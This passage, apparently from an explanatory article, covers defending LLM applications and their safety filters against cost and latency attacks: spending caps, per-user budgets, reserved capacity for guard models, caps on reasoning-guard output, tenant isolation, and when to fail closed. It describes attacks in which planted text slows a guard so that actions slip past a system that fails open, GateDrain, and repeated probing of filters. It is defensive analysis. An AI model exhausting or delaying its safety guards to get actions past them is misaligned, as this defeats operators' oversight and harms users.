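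Developers can also set lower caps, but they need to check whether those caps block requests or only send alerts. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which leave the service running, from hard limits, which block requests. Customers have to turn the hard limit on, and spending can slightly exceed it because enforcement takes time. In an older thread on OpenAI's forum, *Project limits not being respected*, a user reports that a $1 project budget triggered a warning e-mail but blocked nothing. This is one user's account, and OpenAI's current documentation describes hard project limits.

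Google's project spending caps, described in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, can take about 10 minutes to act, and the customer pays for any spending above the cap in the meantime. On the lowest paid tier, the spending rate limit should keep that excess to roughly $10. A separate Google Cloud feature, described in *Manage spend cap budgets*, blocks the whole service until the next budget period starts.

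None of this distinguishes between an application's users. OpenAI applies its limits to organisations and projects, and advises developers to set a further limit for each user. If a typical user sends 20 normal requests a day, those requests cost $0.28 in total. A daily budget of $1 per user would comfortably cover a busy day but would let an attacker's account make only one request at the 32,000-token cap.

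Badly written retries can undo much of this. If one layer of an application makes three attempts and the layer above it does the same, a request that keeps failing is sent nine times. OpenAI warns against such nested loops and notes that failed requests also count towards the rate limit. It recommends waiting longer after each failure and adding a small random delay so that clients don't all retry at the same moment.

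### Limits for the filters

Safety filters need capacity that the main model's traffic can't use up. Anthropic's workspaces, which divide a customer's account, are a simple way to provide this. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute limits one workspace to 30,000, which leaves 10,000 for the others. A developer could run the application in the first workspace and a filter in another. This protects the filter from the developer's own traffic but not from a shortage at Anthropic, which describes its limits as maximums rather than guarantees. If the filter runs at a different provider, it needs a large enough spending cap there. Otherwise the filter could stop for the rest of the month while the main model kept running, and a system that fails open would have no protection.

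Reserved capacity has been tested in image recognition. Bounded Escalation, the defence presented with the GateDrain attack, gives each source an allowance and reserves part of the cloud model's capacity for authenticated clients. According to Gu and colleagues, this protected those clients but didn't limit total use when an attacker had many identities. Adding a combined limit on all unauthenticated requests cut the 99th-percentile delay for honest users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the system then rejected 52.1% of honest unauthenticated requests, up from 2.8%. A text filter can use the same policy, but rejecting half of honest unauthenticated requests might itself achieve the attacker's goal of denying service.

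For reasoning guards, the operator also has to limit the length of the verdict. If T is the normal time for a whole step, f the guard's share of it and D the longest acceptable time, an attack misses the deadline only when it lengthens the guard's work by a factor greater than:

1 + (D/T − 1) / f

The SAFETY SENTRY guard takes up about 30% of a 5.3-second step. If users will accept a 15-second step, the guard can run about seven times as long as normal. That suggests capping its output at about 550 tokens, compared with its usual 78.

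Separating tenants, the customers who share a system, keeps one customer's poisoned document from delaying the others' checks. The operator can give each tenant a queue and have the guard serve the queues in turn, or use a token counter for verdicts. A dedicated guard for each tenant would separate them more completely but would sit idle much of the time.

When a guard reaches its limit without a verdict, the best response depends on the pending action. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, H the damage it would do and C the cost of blocking it. Blocking makes sense when:

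p × H > C

If a block wastes $2 of a developer's time, blocking a command that could destroy $50,000 of data is worthwhile even when only one such command in 25,000 is harmful. For an action that could do at most $5 of damage, the chance of harm would have to exceed 40%. Operators shouldn't estimate that chance from ordinary traffic, because someone who plants text to delay a guard may well be trying to get an action past it. The results for failing closed come from only ten shopping tasks, in which the system blocked most actions, so they provide little evidence about a policy that varies by action.

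Rate limits also make it harder to probe a filter repeatedly. The search for a document that blocks one question in a retrieval system took about 5,000 queries, which would take less than an hour and a half at 60 queries a minute but 50 days at 100 a day. Limiting only refused requests would inconvenience fewer people. A chemist who is wrongly refused about once a day would exceed a daily limit of five refusals on fewer than one day in a thousand, if the refusals are independent. But such limits do little against an attacker who has many accounts, and nothing against one who can practise on a downloaded copy of the filter. They are also weak against attacks that need few attempts, such as GateDrain, which needed at most 31 per picture.

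### Honest users with long tasks

TrackShield sets its caps at the 99th percentile of normal traffic. An operator who capped answer length the same way would cut off 1% of answers to legitimate requests, or 10,000 out of a million a day. If that percentile were 8,000 tokens, the operator would also pay 16 cents for each unfinished answer, or $1,600 a day. The cap would mostly affect users with the hardest problems or the longest documents, who may also be the highest-paying customers.

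Training a model to reason more briefly can let the operator lower a hard token cap without cutting off more answers to legitimate requests. Gu and colleagues cite CoT-Valve, which adjusts a model's weights to shorten its reasoning. On school mathematics, it cut the average from 741 to 225 tokens and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2%, but it doesn't guarantee short reasoning under attack. Conformal Thinking, another method they describe, stops reasoning once the model's confidence seems high enough or further work seems unlikely to help. It should handle hard questions better than a fixed cap, though nobody has shown that it withstands an attacker who tries to keep the model's confidence low.

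Long jobs can also go through a separate queue. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer batch processing for work that doesn't need an immediate answer, and Anthropic exempts it from its limits on sudden growth in usage. Results take longer, but the jobs don't compete with people who are chatting.

An agent can't always move to a batch queue, and stopping it halfway through may leave a file half edited. The application should therefore reserve part of the budget to save the work, then ask the user whether to continue. A user who requested a two-line fix will probably notice that something is wrong when the agent asks to spend a second dollar on it.
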